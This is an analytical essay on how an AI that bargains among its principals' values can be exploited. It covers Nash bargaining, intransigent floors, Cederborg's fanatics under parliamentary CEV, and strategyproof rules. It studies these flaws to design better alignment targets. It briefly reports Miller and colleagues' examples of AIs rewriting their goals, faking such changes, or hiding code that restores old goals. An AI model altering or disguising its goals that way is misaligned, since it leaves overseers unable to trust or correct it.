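# Designing AI value bargaining so that adopting intransigent values does not pay

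## How adopting an uncompromising value can win more in a bargain

Value bargaining is a way for an artificial intelligence (AI) to decide what to do when the people it serves, its principals, want different things. The AI acts on the outcome of a bargain among their values, which the principals may negotiate themselves or the AI may work out for them. Nobody has to settle whose values are correct, and a bargain can often suit several principals better than a vote or a fight would. But bargains tend to favor people who are hard to satisfy. If the AI gives more to whoever will not compromise, its principals have a reason to become uncompromising before it examines their values.

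The best-known proposal in this area is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes that a very powerful AI should do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. CEV considers how strong and settled people's wishes are, as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled wish of 60%. A later encyclopedia entry, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, applies this to animals. It says a small minority that strongly opposes hurting them should be able to prevent it, because hardly anyone else would gain much from hurting them. That seems a good feature, but it also gives weight to strength of feeling, which people can sometimes change.

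### The Nash solution

Most formal work on bargaining goes back to a short paper by the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, describes two people who can cooperate in more than one way, and gives each a utility function, a set of numbers for how much that person values each outcome. One outcome has a special role, the one in which they fail to agree. This is the reference point, and each person's gain from a deal is the utility of the deal minus the utility of the reference point. The Nash solution is the outcome x that makes the product of the gains as large as possible:

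(u_A(x) − d_A) × (u_B(x) − d_B)

Here u_A and u_B are the two utilities, and d_A and d_B are their values at the reference point, which neither person may end up below. Nash listed conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only the product meets them all. These include that there is no other available outcome that both parties would prefer, that parties in symmetric positions gain equally, and that removing options they would not have chosen does not change the choice.

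Multiplying one person's utilities by a constant doesn't change the outcome, because it multiplies every product by the same amount. A principal therefore gets no more by insisting that everything matters a thousand times more to her than to anyone else. But changing the point from which her gains are measured does change the result.

Designers who want to favor one party can do so openly, through bargaining weights. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the weighted rule, which raises each party's gain to a power, with the powers adding up to one, and maximizes the product of the results. With equal powers, this is the ordinary Nash solution.

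The reference point can also favor one party. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two factions in a winner-take-all race to control the first artificial general intelligence. One wants to preserve wild ecosystems and the other wants to end the suffering in them. Without a deal, each side's expected payoff is its chance of winning the race. In Tomasik's example, the odds are 80 to 20 and total victory is worth 100. The Nash solution gives the stronger side about 88 and the weaker side about 34. Both get more than they could expect from fighting, but the stronger side still gets far more than the weaker one.

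### Dividing 100 units

Suppose an AI has 100 units of some resource to divide between two principals, A and B. Each values a share in proportion to its size, and if they do not agree, neither gets anything. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their shares, so each gets 50.

Now B takes on a new value. Any share up to 80 is worth nothing to B, and a share b above 80 has utility (b − 80)/20, so that 90 units are worth one half and all 100 are worth one. This is an intransigent value, one whose holder counts most compromises as no better than no agreement. The AI now maximizes

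(100 − b) × (b − 80)/20

which is zero at b = 80 and at b = 100 and has its peak halfway between. B gets 90 and A gets 10. A has no better option, since 10 units beat none. By the values that B started with, which simply counted units, B has gone from 50 to 90.

Dividing by 20 does not affect this result. B has in effect raised the starting point for counting B's gains from 0 to 80 units, and the AI splits the remaining 20 equally between A and B. With a floor of t units, B gets (100 + t)/2, which is 80 units for a floor of 60 and 99 for a floor of 98. As long as A stays flexible, B gets more by adopting a more extreme value.

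The example assumes that the AI must choose one definite division, but Nash's theory also allows the parties to agree on a lottery. A coin toss for all 100 units would give A an expected 50 units and B an expected utility of one half. The product is 25, against 5 for the split of 10 and 90, so the rule would select the coin toss. B would then expect 50 units, the same as without the new value. But B can avoid this by adopting a slightly harsher value, on which a small share is worse than no deal. If the formula (b − 80)/20 also applies below 80, agreeing to receive nothing counts as −4, while a failure to agree still counts as 0. No lottery then improves on the sure division, and B again gets 90 units.

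Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) also describe the harsher kind in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. In their example, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one would suffer enormous disutility from receiving less than 80% of the money, the other will probably hand over at least $80. They add that if both agents had this utility function, they would both get nothing.

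### The choice to adopt is a game of Chicken

A can reason just as B did. If both adopt the new value, each needs more than 80 units out of 100 to gain anything at all. No division is acceptable and both get 0. Counted in units, and so by the values that each held at the start, the possible results are these:

| | A stays flexible | A adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **B stays flexible** | A 50, B 50 | A 90, B 10 |
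| **B adopts** | A 10, B 90 | A 0, B 0 |

Game theorists call this structure Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Each wants the other to swerve, but the worst result for both is that neither does. The game has two stable outcomes in which neither side chooses at random. In one, A adopts the uncompromising value and B gives way, and in the other the roles are reversed. Nothing in the situation determines which outcome will occur.

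There is one more equilibrium, in which each party adopts the uncompromising value with the same probability q. If B adopts it, B gets 90 when A stays flexible and nothing otherwise, which averages 90(1 − q). If B stays flexible, B gets 50 when A does too and 10 otherwise, which averages 50(1 − q) + 10q. The two averages must be equal, since otherwise B would always take the better option. This gives 40(1 − q) = 10q, so q = 0.8.

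Each party then adopts the intransigent value with probability 0.8. Both adopt it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and agreement fails. In another 32% of cases only one adopts it and takes 90 units, and in the remaining 4% neither does and they split the units evenly. Each party can expect 90 × 0.2 = 18 units on average, compared with 50 if both had kept their original values.

The damage grows with the floor. For any floor t above 50, the same calculation gives q = t/100, where q is each party's probability of adopting the floor. With a floor of 60, agreement fails 36% of the time and each party expects 32 units. With a floor of 90, it fails 81% of the time and each expects 9.5 units. Floors below 50 are harmless. Each party does better by adopting one whatever the other does, but the two demands are compatible, so each gets 50 again.

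These percentages may be more natural to read as describing a large population. If principals meet in random pairs, the equilibrium is one in which 80% of them hold the hard value. The percentages shouldn't be taken as a forecast, since few people choose their values at random. Miller and colleagues describe such a mixture for AIs that can have either an "Aggressive" or a "Passive" utility function. Aggressive AIs get their way against Passive ones but waste their resources fighting each other, so some of each kind persist. The calculation assumes that neither party sees what the other has done. If B's change is visible and comes first, A's best reply is to stay flexible and take the 10. Both parties then want to move first, which starts a commitment race, where each tries to bind itself before the other does.

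### Lying, committing and changing

So far B's values have really changed. B could get the same 90 units in two easier ways, and an AI would have to deal with each differently.

B could lie about its preferences. Nash excluded this by assuming that each bargainer knows the other's preferences, but without that assumption a bargainer can gain by lying. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country that negotiates with the European Union over a tariff between 0 and 1, and wants it high. If the country's utility is the square root of the tariff and it reports this truthfully, the Nash solution is a tariff of one third. If it claims that its utility is proportional to the tariff, it gets one half. A liar's actual values don't change, so an AI that could read people's values directly would not be fooled.

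B could also publicly commit to refusing anything below 80, either by signing a contract with a ruinous penalty for accepting less or by handing the decision to a machine that rejects lower offers. B still values every unit equally and would be glad to get 20, so an AI that reads B's values correctly finds nothing unusual in them. Whether the commitment wins B anything depends on whether the bargaining rule is based on what B values or on what B will accept.

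A real change of values is the hardest of these to counter, because there is no falsehood to expose. When the AI examines B's values, it finds that B really does regard 80 units as worthless.

Miller and colleagues argue that an AI would usually want to rewrite its own utility function when three conditions hold: it expects the change to serve its old utility function better, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. They also point out that an agent does better by faking a change than by making one, because an agent that has really changed will sometimes act against its old goals. Other agents know this and will look for evidence that is hard to fake, which pushes agents back toward changes that are real, or nearly so. An AI might, for instance, change its goals but hide code that later changes them back, and the fear of such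 tricks lowers the value of even an honest change.

A change of values can also turn out badly by the same values that made it look worthwhile. In another of their examples, an AI that wants only paperclips agrees to value thumbtacks equally in order to win an ally. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens both with war. Giving in and adopting the third AI's values now looks worthwhile to the first AI, given its mixed values. It ends up hating paperclips, even though both changes looked sensible at the time.

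The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh had already defended changes of this sort for rational agents in general. In *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, MacIntosh (1992) considers a nuclear power that wants as little harm as possible. An enemy will attack unless this power would truly retaliate, yet retaliating after an attack would only add to the harm. The philosopher David Gauthier had argued that it is rational here to adopt a disposition to retaliate and then act on it, while still preferring less harm, which is close to what B does with a commitment. MacIntosh thinks that the power should change what it prefers. Its concern about harm gives it a reason to start preferring retaliation if an attack comes, since it will then very probably never be attacked.

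The agent adopts the new preference as a means of deterrence, but it then prefers retaliation for its own sake. The preference therefore persists after deterrence has failed, when retaliation is pointless by the agent's old standard. Similarly, if B had changed its values in this way and faced another agent that had done the same, all 100 units would go to waste, and B would not wish it had settled for 20.

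Gregory Kavka had considered and rejected the same idea. He thought that such an agent arranges its own corruption. MacIntosh replies that the agent violates no standard of rationality, because the change was rational given its original preferences and the later act is rational given the preferences it has by then. He grants that human psychology may not allow such a change. Some people could acquire a new basic preference only through a long and burdensome process of conditioning, and that burden must be counted in deciding whether the change is rational. Others may care most about staying true to themselves, and for them the change would not be rational.

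The argument seems sound, but it shows only that a change of values can be rational when the agent expects to gain from it. In the 100-unit game, the agent can expect to gain only if the other party is more than 20% likely to stay flexible. MacIntosh also says that the revision should be as small as possible, so the nuclear power should go on hating harm, except in retaliation against attackers whom its readiness could have deterred. If B followed this advice, B would insist on 80 units only against people who tend to give in, and would be easygoing otherwise. Few religious or moral convictions have such convenient exceptions, so other people might be able to tell that B's value was adopted for bargaining.

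### Real bargains and simulated ones

How much this matters depends on whether the bargain really takes place. Kıbrıs notes that theorists read a bargaining rule either as describing what negotiators will agree to or as prescribing a fair result, much as an arbitrator would. Proposals for AI differ in the same way.

In a real bargain the principals can walk away, just as the factions in Tomasik's race can go back to racing. If the division needs B's consent and B will not take less than 80 units, A has to accept a small share or get nothing, even if everyone else finds B's demand outrageous.

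In a simulated bargain, the AI calculates what representatives of the principals' values would agree on and then carries it out. *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* applies this method to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. That person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how credible it seems, and does what the parliament would decide. The delegates are imaginary, so they cannot block the decision by walking out. Likewise, an AI that needs nobody's consent could divide the units 50–50 despite B's floor of 80, leaving A with 50 units and B with 50 that B considers worthless. "No agreement" is only a number in a formula that the designers wrote, so the formula determines how much B's stubbornness affects the result.

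This helps anyone defending the scheme, but few proposals are entirely simulated. CEV is a mixed case. The Arbital article defends counting everyone now alive, partly for a political reason: living people can protest or withdraw their support from the project, whereas animals, the dead and beings on distant planets cannot. Yet CEV would also count small children and tribes that have never heard of AI, who have no support to withdraw and are included mainly out of decency. A reader objected below the article that if the aim is to avoid conflict, each person should get enough influence to have no incentive to defect, and equal shares would drastically cut the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

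A simulated bargain probably depends on a real one over whether to build the AI and which rule to give it. A group that can block the project can hold out for a rule that suits it. The designers can choose how the formula treats stubbornness only to the extent that they did not have to concede that choice in the real bargain.

### Strategic adopters and sincere holders

B is a strategic adopter, someone who took on an intransigent value because of what it would win. A sincere holder has the same kind of value for reasons unconnected with any bargain. Suppose instead that the 100 units are hectares of land and that 80 of them are an ancestral burial ground. B's community believes that the ground must stay whole and that half of it is no better than none. They are sincere holders because they believed this long before anyone thought of asking an AI to divide the land.

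The Nash solution gives the strategic adopter the same 90 units as the community with the burial ground. Kıbrıs observes that Nash's model treats two negotiations as the same problem if they have the same possible payoffs and the same disagreement point, however else they differ. The solution therefore doesn't depend on where a utility function came from.

For the same reason, a defense against the adopter can wrong the community. If the AI disregards floors of this kind and divides the land 50–50, the adopter loses nothing by their original values and only fails to gain from the new ones, as the defense intended. The community gets 50 hectares with a boundary through the graves, which is worth nothing by the only values its members ever had. They bear this loss because of a trick that someone else might have played.

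The problem is harder if MacIntosh is right about what a change of values involves, because an adopter who has changed completely minds the loss as much as the community does. The two then want the same thing and differ only in how they came to want it. On MacIntosh's view an agent's present preferences are its real ones, which suggests that the adopter's loss is as real as the community's. One can answer that the adopter chose the risk and that making concessions would encourage others to do the same. That answer seems right to the extent that people choose such changes with the bargain in mind. But it is a weak reason to refuse the adopter's children, who may have grown up with the value and never bargained over anything.

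People who sincerely hold an uncompromising value can sometimes still accept a deal. Tomasik discusses sacred values, such as those at stake in disputes over holy places, and reports that offering people money tends to make them less willing to give way, though they may concede one sacred thing in return for another. He also describes agents whose returns increase with scale. If the worth of a mind grew with the square of its size, an agent that wanted to build one would prefer an even chance of getting all the matter in the universe to getting half of it for certain. Such an agent isn't being tactical, and a lottery would serve it well. A lottery might also serve the community, since a coin toss for the whole 100 hectares gives its members an even chance of keeping the burial ground intact, and a strategic adopter with the same utility function would not profit from it. But some people would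 regard gambling with the graves as a desecration in itself, and like the harsher B, they would not be satisfied by any lottery.

The AI could try to distinguish people who genuinely hold an uncompromising value from people who adopt one as a negotiating tactic. Yudkowsky makes this distinction in a note he added to the Arbital article in 2023. The note concerns people who would rather ruin things for others, genuinely and not as a negotiating tactic, and the power they gain when the reference point gives everyone an equal chance of deciding everything. The distinction is harder to make in practice. Miller and colleagues remark that refusing to settle for less than $80 out of $100 looks close to blackmail, then ask how it differs from a reasonable request for $50, or from a barista refusing to hand over a latte for less than $3.95.

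## Parliamentary CEV: a reference point that rewards the wish to do harm

In the 100-unit example, neither party got anything if they failed to agree, which helped whichever party was harder to satisfy. Parliamentary CEV, a version of coherent extrapolated volition that settles disagreements in an imaginary parliament, measures gains from a different reference point. Under this approach, a party gains nothing by being stubborn about its own share, but it can gain a great deal by wanting other people to suffer.

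### A parliament that expects a lottery

The parliament of moral theories described earlier goes back to *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009). In his example, a person thinks egoism is 90% likely to be true and utilitarianism 10% likely, so the egoist delegates could win every vote. Bostrom wanted the utilitarian delegates to get their way on what they cared about most, so that this person might live selfishly but still give some money to research on threats to human survival.

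He therefore added a trick in which the delegates believe that a lottery will settle the vote, so that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, and the delegates never find out. Because the majority believes in the lottery, it has to take the other delegates seriously, and the person consulting the parliament never has to act on an unpopular option that won by chance.

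Toby Newberry and Toby Ord worked out the idea in *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* (2021). They wanted the lottery to prevent a tyranny of the majority. Any option that gets votes seems to have a chance, so even a large majority gains by bargaining with small groups. In their example, Kira uses 100 delegates to choose dinner. Forty want the pork pie, which the other 60 reject, and ten of those 60 also strongly object to the clams. Nobody strongly objects to the lentil curry, so the delegates will probably settle on that.

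In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky suggested using Bostrom's parliament for CEV, with delegates representing people instead of theories. This was supposed to let a small minority protect animals. He did not spell out the procedure, but the natural reading is that each living person has a delegate.

If the delegates make no deal, each votes for their own side's favorite outcome and expects the result to be drawn at random from the votes. This is the random-dictator baseline, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) define in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* as the point where each party's favorite option is chosen with a probability equal to that party's weight. Their other candidates for the baseline include "doing nothing" and a point at which every party gets its worst available outcome. Because moral theories cannot really walk out of a negotiation, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt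 think one should pick whichever point leads to sensible decisions.

People had already argued about this choice in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* (2014), an online attempt to make Bostrom's model precise. One participant thought the lottery was the natural reference point. Another suggested the life of an ordinary decent person, who is kind to family, cheats a little on taxes and does not murder anyone. The first replied that the model already specified what happens without a deal, and saw no justification for using anything else. The suggestion would have put an important limit on how bad the reference point could get.

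In the 100-unit example, the new baseline makes B's floor of 80 units useless. Without a deal, each party now has an even chance of getting everything. Under B's hard value, this coin toss is as good as a sure 90 units, but A expects 50 units from it and will not accept 10. No division or lottery is better for both than the toss, so B can expect only the 50 units B would have had anyway. The harsher version of that value gains B nothing extra either, because "no deal" now means the same toss.

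### Cederborg's fanatics

Thomas Cederborg, who studies which goals would be safe to give a powerful AI, found the flaw in this scheme. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), he assumes that every delegate represents their principal perfectly and that the parliament votes only once, on what kind of successor AI to build.

A tiny group of fanatics regards everyone else as heretics and wants the AI to hurt them as much as possible. The fanatics sincerely believe that heretics deserve eternal torture. But they are willing to compromise, and would rather have a large chance of a lesser punishment than a small chance of the worst one.

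The fanatics' delegates believe in the lottery, so they think that voting for the worst punishment gives it a small chance of happening. Without a better offer, that is the best they can do for the people they represent. The heretics' delegates also believe in the lottery, and even a small chance of the worst thing a very clever AI could devise terrifies them. They can remove that chance only by getting the fanatics' delegates to vote for something else, which the fanatics' delegates will do if most of the heretics' delegates join them in voting for the lesser punishment. Most of the heretics' delegates agree, so the lesser punishment gets the most votes and the AI carries it out.

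The lesser punishment can be almost arbitrarily bad, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's illustration, the AI creates 10^15 minds for each heretic, designed to make that heretic care about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10^15 subjective years.

The lottery that everyone feared never takes place. If the fanatics had refused every compromise, the others could have voted together and easily beaten them. The heretics' delegates accept a real punishment to avoid a risk they believe in only because someone misled them about the voting rules.

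One reader objected that this was a kind of Pascal's mugging, an argument in which a tiny chance of an enormous harm outweighs everything else. If there are limits to how bad an outcome can be for a person, the worst punishment may be hardly worse than the lesser one, in which case the heretics have little reason to give in. Cederborg answered that one fanatic in a hundred, or even in a thousand, is not a tiny chance in this sense. He also described milder cases, such as fanatics who would spare any heretic willing to convert. A reviewer of the original post thought that an example with five people, one of them a sadist, and some cake would be enough to show the problem.

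A delegate in the parliament can gain influence by making the lottery worse for everyone else. Newberry and Ord counted resistance to fanaticism among the parliament's advantages, because a theory cannot gain influence just by implying that more is at stake. They were right that this does not change the theory's number of delegates, but its delegates can still gain influence by making the lottery worse. This rarely matters for the parliament's original purpose, which is to weigh the moral theories that one person finds plausible. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) points out that it would be very surprising if a delegate for one of those theories wanted to hurt the others. But among billions of people, some are certain to want to hurt others.

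### Yudkowsky's numbers

Yudkowsky accepted the objection, and in 2023 he added a note to the Arbital article that puts numbers on it. Suppose that 1% of people would like to create hell for everyone else. For the other 99%, heaven is worth 1, an empty future is worth 0 and hell is worth −100. If they make no deal, they expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

An outcome worth 0 is slightly better than that, so the 99% would rather let these spoilers have the whole future, on condition that they hurt nobody, than face the lottery.

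The numbers are only just bad enough to push the reference point below zero. With hell at −100, this happens once spoilers make up more than one person in 101. For a single spoiler among eight billion people to have the same effect, hell would have to be about eight billion times as bad as heaven is good.

The calculation gives the worst deal the majority would accept, and a bargaining rule might give them a better one. Suppose that the future can be divided like the 100 units and that the spoilers would enjoy harmless control of it almost as much as hell. The Nash solution multiplies everyone's gains together, so a group's weight grows with its numbers. If the majority gets a share x, its gain over the reference point is x + 0.01 and the spoilers' gain is 0.99 − x. These gains add up to 1, and the majority gets 99% of the total because it is 99% of the population, so x is 0.98. The spoilers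 end up with 2% of the future, twice their share of the population. For them to get all of it, hell would have to be about 9,900 times as bad as heaven is good.

So the Nash solution gives much better protection than Yudkowsky's note suggests, but only while the possible harm is moderate. Nobody knows how much suffering a superintelligent AI could cause, and the more it could cause, the more of the future the spoilers get.

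Yudkowsky called the objection more than enough reason to reject this baseline. He added that anyone who could not reliably see the point, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He did not propose a replacement.

### Why ill will would spread

Cederborg's fanatics sincerely hold their values. But the parliament's outcome, like the Nash solution, does not depend on how people came to want what they want, so if it rewards the fanatics, it also rewards anyone who can become like them.

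Suppose that the AI could also hurt A, at no cost in units, and that this would be as bad for A as getting 100 units is good. B comes to want it a little, just enough to order it as dictator. B's own prospects without a deal hardly change, and are still worth about 50 units. But A now has an even chance of 100 or −100, which averages 0. The Nash solution maximizes

(100 − b) × (b − 50)

and gives B 75 units. If the harm were twice as bad, B would get all 100. Each extra unit of harm wins B another quarter of a unit until nothing is left for A. The AI never actually hurts A in any of these cases. As Cederborg puts it, the more harm someone wants to inflict, the more power that person gets.

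A can do the same. If each wants to hurt the other equally badly, both expect equally little from the lottery, and the Nash solution again gives them 50 units each. Ill will increases a party's share whatever the other party does. It raises B's share from 50 to 75 if A is benevolent, and from 25 to 50 if A also bears ill will. This differs from the game of Chicken, where it was better to stay flexible against a stubborn opponent. If both parties reason this way, they end up with the same units as before, but each now sincerely wants a powerful AI to hurt the other.

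In a comment that the Polymath participants discussed, Bostrom said that the delegates should not engage in blackmail, though he had no full definition of it. Such a ban might stop a delegate from threatening something that their principal doesn't want, but it would not stop B's delegate, because B really does want to hurt A and the delegate is only voting accordingly.

Some hatred rests on false beliefs and would probably disappear once CEV corrected them, but B's hatred need not rest on any. B adopted it after correctly working out that doing so would be to its advantage, and on MacIntosh's view it is now as real as any other preference.

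Most people could not make themselves hate someone for gain, but a community could teach its children to hate. Some people may need little teaching. In the discussion of Cederborg's work, a reader cited questionnaire results in which over 16% of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. Agreeing with a statement has no consequences, so far fewer would probably act on it, but Yudkowsky's example requires only 1%.

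### Allowing only Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. If the delegates could vote only for such changes, nobody could vote for torture. This fix came out of an exchange between Cederborg and the AI safety researcher known as Davidad. *A list of core AI safety problems* (Davidad, 2023) proposed seeking a Nash bargain measured from the random-dictator baseline. Cederborg objected that fanatics would dominate the bargain, and Davidad replied that the dictator would choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence.

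Cederborg answers that there are no Pareto improvements among billions of people, because whatever a powerful AI does, including nothing, makes things worse for someone. In the discussions, he describes two believers, Gregg and Jeff, who disagree about who is a heretic, and everyone on Earth is a heretic to at least one of them. Both think it wrong to improve a heretic's life, so at least one of them would object to helping any given person.

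A reader thought that large enough gains could compensate such people, and imagined nine heretics and a fanatic sharing 20 cakes. The fanatic resents every cake a heretic gets, but would still be better off if he got 11 and each heretic got one. Cederborg replied that some people cannot be compensated this way, such as Bob, who thinks an AI that leaves heretics unpunished is unethical and would rather have no AI than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world. The reader came to agree that Bob's objection was decisive if the alternative was a world without superintelligence, and suggested comparing with a world where the AI exists but does nothing. Cederborg then imagined someone who would not mind an AI that never acts, but would object as soon as it acted.

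Objectors who are sincere, bear no hatred and demand little can still block everything. In another of Cederborg's examples, builders in ancient Egypt took the stones of one temple to build a second, and both are now in ruins. Intef believes that anyone with the power to do so must use the stones to restore the first temple, and Ahmose believes the same about the second. Neither will accept an AI that fails in what he considers its duty, so no AI is acceptable to both.

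Cederborg seems right that giving every person a strict veto would rule out nearly any use of a powerful AI. The designers would therefore need a principle for choosing which objections to ignore.

Parliamentary CEV also rewards ill will when Pareto improvements exist. The reader's fanatic gets 11 cakes, while an equal division would give each person two. In the 100-unit example, suppose that neither party has anything without the AI, and that B dislikes A getting a unit as much as B likes getting one. Any change that leaves B no worse off must then give B at least as many units as A. As dictator, A could take only 50 units, while B could take all 100. A therefore expects 25 units from the lottery, and B ends up with 75.

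### Dropping the lottery

If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, they would have no reason to fear a handful of fanatics, but no reason to fear a large minority either. Cederborg imagines a united 51% who would mildly prefer that the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Their votes would be enough to make that happen. They would also get their way with any AI that must choose an option whenever that option would beat every other one in a two-way vote.

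In ordinary politics, a majority that cared so little would not risk a civil war to carry out the persecution. A sufficiently powerful AI could do it without risk or loss to the majority. The pretended lottery brings the risk back, and Cederborg thinks this majority would give up its plan at once.

A designer can avoid both the lottery and majority rule by measuring gains from one of the other reference points that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list, but those can reward other kinds of values. If the reference point is "doing nothing", and that gives neither party any units, B again gets 90 units with its harsher floor of 80.

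### Ignoring hostile preferences

Cederborg's own fix, proposed in the 2023 post, keeps the lottery but changes which preferences count. The AI would consider a preference about a person only if the preference expresses concern for that person's well-being, or if that person would approve of the AI considering it. No heretic would approve of the fanatics' preference, so the AI would ignore it and the fanatics' delegates would have nothing to bargain with.

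This works very well on the 100-unit example. The AI ignores both B's wish to hurt A and B's resentment of A's share, so each party again has an even chance of getting everything. With those odds, a floor of 80 units doesn't help B either, so B gets 50 units with any of the values considered so far.

The rule is harder on people with sincere views about what others deserve. The survivors of a massacre may want its organizer to stay in prison, and the organizer is unlikely to approve. People can also disagree about what counts as concern for someone's well-being, since some persecutors have believed that they were saving their victims' souls. Cederborg thinks that any common-sense reading of the terms would remove the threat of the worst punishment, which is probably true for fanatics who openly want heretics to suffer.

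Other preferences are harder to classify. A reader suggested a narrower rule that would allow people to want Dave to stop cracking his knuckles but not to want him to suffer. Cederborg replied that a fanatic might want heretics to undergo a particular treatment without caring whether they suffered, or might object to living under an AI that failed to punish them. The second preference is also a problem for Cederborg's rule, because it appears to be about the AI.

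Some dangerous preferences do not concern people. Yudkowsky's note on Arbital covers both people who want to thwart others and people whose wishes merely happen to have that effect. Suppose B comes to love lakes and wants to flood the valley where A lives. B would want the lake just as much if the valley were empty. If the flood would be as bad for A as 100 units are good, B again gets 75 units from the bargain. Cederborg's rule gives the AI no reason to ignore B's preference, because that preference is only about a valley.

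## Bargaining rules that resist false preferences and threats

A designer who cannot list every dangerous preference could look for a bargaining rule under which nobody gains by having one. Economists have worked for decades on the closely related problem of how to stop people from lying about what they want. They call a rule strategyproof if nobody can get a result they truly prefer by misreporting their preferences.

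This work also applies to an AI that reads minds and would catch every lie. Suppose B could get more units by pretending to have certain values. If B really adopts those values, the AI reads them and B gets the same units. So whenever B could gain by lying, B could also gain by really changing values, as long as B is able to make the change and the gain is judged by the values B started with. By the same reasoning, a strategyproof rule gives people nothing to gain in the bargain by changing their values, whether or not the AI can read them.

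### How much a liar can win

The usual bargaining rules are about as far from strategyproof as possible. In *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, Stuart_Armstrong (2013) proves that a party who knows everyone's preferences and faces an honest opponent can, by misreporting its own, secure any outcome that both parties prefer to the reference point, as long as that outcome is not a lottery.

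The proof is that a liar can lower its declared utility for every admissible outcome except the one it wants, until each of the others looks worse to it than no agreement. The rule never leaves a party below the reference point, so it can select only the outcome the liar wants. Having an outsider set the reference point does not help, because the lie does not change it.

Lotteries make the lie a little harder under the Nash solution. Suppose the AI hands out whole units and B wants 99 of them. B declares that 99 units are worth 1, no agreement is worth 0 and every other division is worth −1. The Nash solution can still mix B's outcome with one in which A gets everything. If p is the probability that A gets everything, the product of the gains is

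(1 + 99p) × (1 − 2p)

which is largest when p is about one quarter. B has to exaggerate more. If B declares that the other divisions are worth −K, the second factor becomes 1 − (1 + K)p, and once K reaches 98, any chance of A getting everything lowers the product. B then gets 99 units for certain.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, another standard rule, gives each party the same fraction of the gain it would get from its favorite outcome. To get 99 of the 100 units, B must appear to receive only 1% of its maximum gain, because A would receive 1% of its own. B can declare that all 100 units are worth 1, that 99 are worth 0.01 and that every other division is worth −100. The rule then awards B the 99 units.

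If both parties lie like this, they usually end up at the reference point. If A and B each insist on 99 units, both get nothing, just as when both adopt a floor of 80.

Lying does less damage if the AI restricts what preferences people may declare. In *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, Crawford and Varian (1979) studied two people who divide a single good by the Nash solution. The two may declare only concave utility functions, on which each extra unit is worth no more than the one before. Each does best to claim that every unit is worth the same, whatever the other claims. Both therefore make this claim, and they divide the good equally.

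B cannot get more than half against someone who makes this claim. If B declares a utility function u, the Nash solution gives B the share b at which u(b) equals (100 − b) times the declared value of one more unit. If u is concave and starts at zero, u(b) is also at least b times that value. So 100 − b is at least b, and B gets at most 50. With several goods, Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, found that under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, mutual lying can lead to the division that the parties would reach by trading in a market with equal incomes.

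The same restriction would stop B from profiting by a floor of 80 units if the AI also had to treat receiving nothing and having no agreement as equally good. The milder version of B's hard value is flat up to 80 and then rises, so it is not concave and the restriction excludes it. The harsher version is a straight line, which counts as concave, so the restriction allows it. But B wins 90 units with it only by ranking receiving nothing below having no agreement, which the added condition rules out.

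But this works against a real change of values only because the AI ignores the values people actually have. The community with the burial ground cannot truthfully declare a concave function, because the last hectare of graves is worth far more to it than the first. The AI would have to replace the community's values with milder ones, and the boundary would go through the graves again.

*Lying in negotiations*, a follow-up by Stuart_Armstrong, extends his result to every bargaining rule that depends only on the parties' utilities and the reference point. Under any such rule, a liar can choose any outcome that some possible partner's preferences would have produced. Armstrong's suggested remedies include inspecting the other party's code and history, hiding one's own preferences and bargaining with many people at once. Inspection works on liars but not on people whose preferences have really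 changed. Hiding one's preferences makes it harder to design a precise lie, but a floor doesn't need to be precise. In the 100-unit game, B only has to think that A is more than 20% likely to be flexible.

### Putting everyone's preferences on the same scale

Instead of bargaining, a designer could put everyone's utilities on a common scale and choose the outcome with the highest total. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers an AI that rescales each person's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average, so that nobody could gain by multiplying their utilities by a thousand.

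Cederborg's counterexample is Bob, who gives the highest possible utility to exactly one outcome and the lowest to all the others. Because his utilities vary so little, the AI has to scale them up. If there are N possible outcomes, his one good outcome ends up about √N above the rest. Someone who thinks half the outcomes are good and half are bad has utilities of 1 and −1 on the same scale, and loses at most 2 if the AI chooses Bob's outcome.

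Bob therefore outvotes n such people once √N is greater than 2n. To outvote eight billion, he needs about 2.6 × 10^20 possible outcomes. An AI choosing what kind of successor to build has far more options than that. Bob wins whatever his favorite outcome is, even if everyone else considers it the worst possible. Cederborg notes that a person weighing moral theories faces less of this danger, because they choose among far fewer actions.

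Dividing 100 units shows the effect. If both parties value every unit equally, all divisions have the same total and the rule favors none of them. Now suppose B comes to care only about getting all 100. There are 101 ways to divide whole units, and after rescaling, getting everything is worth 10.1 to B, while A loses at most 3.4, so the AI gives B everything. Equal variance stops people from gaining by claiming to care more, but it rewards them for caring about fewer things, as people with uncompromising values often do.

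### Gibbard's theorem and random dictatorship

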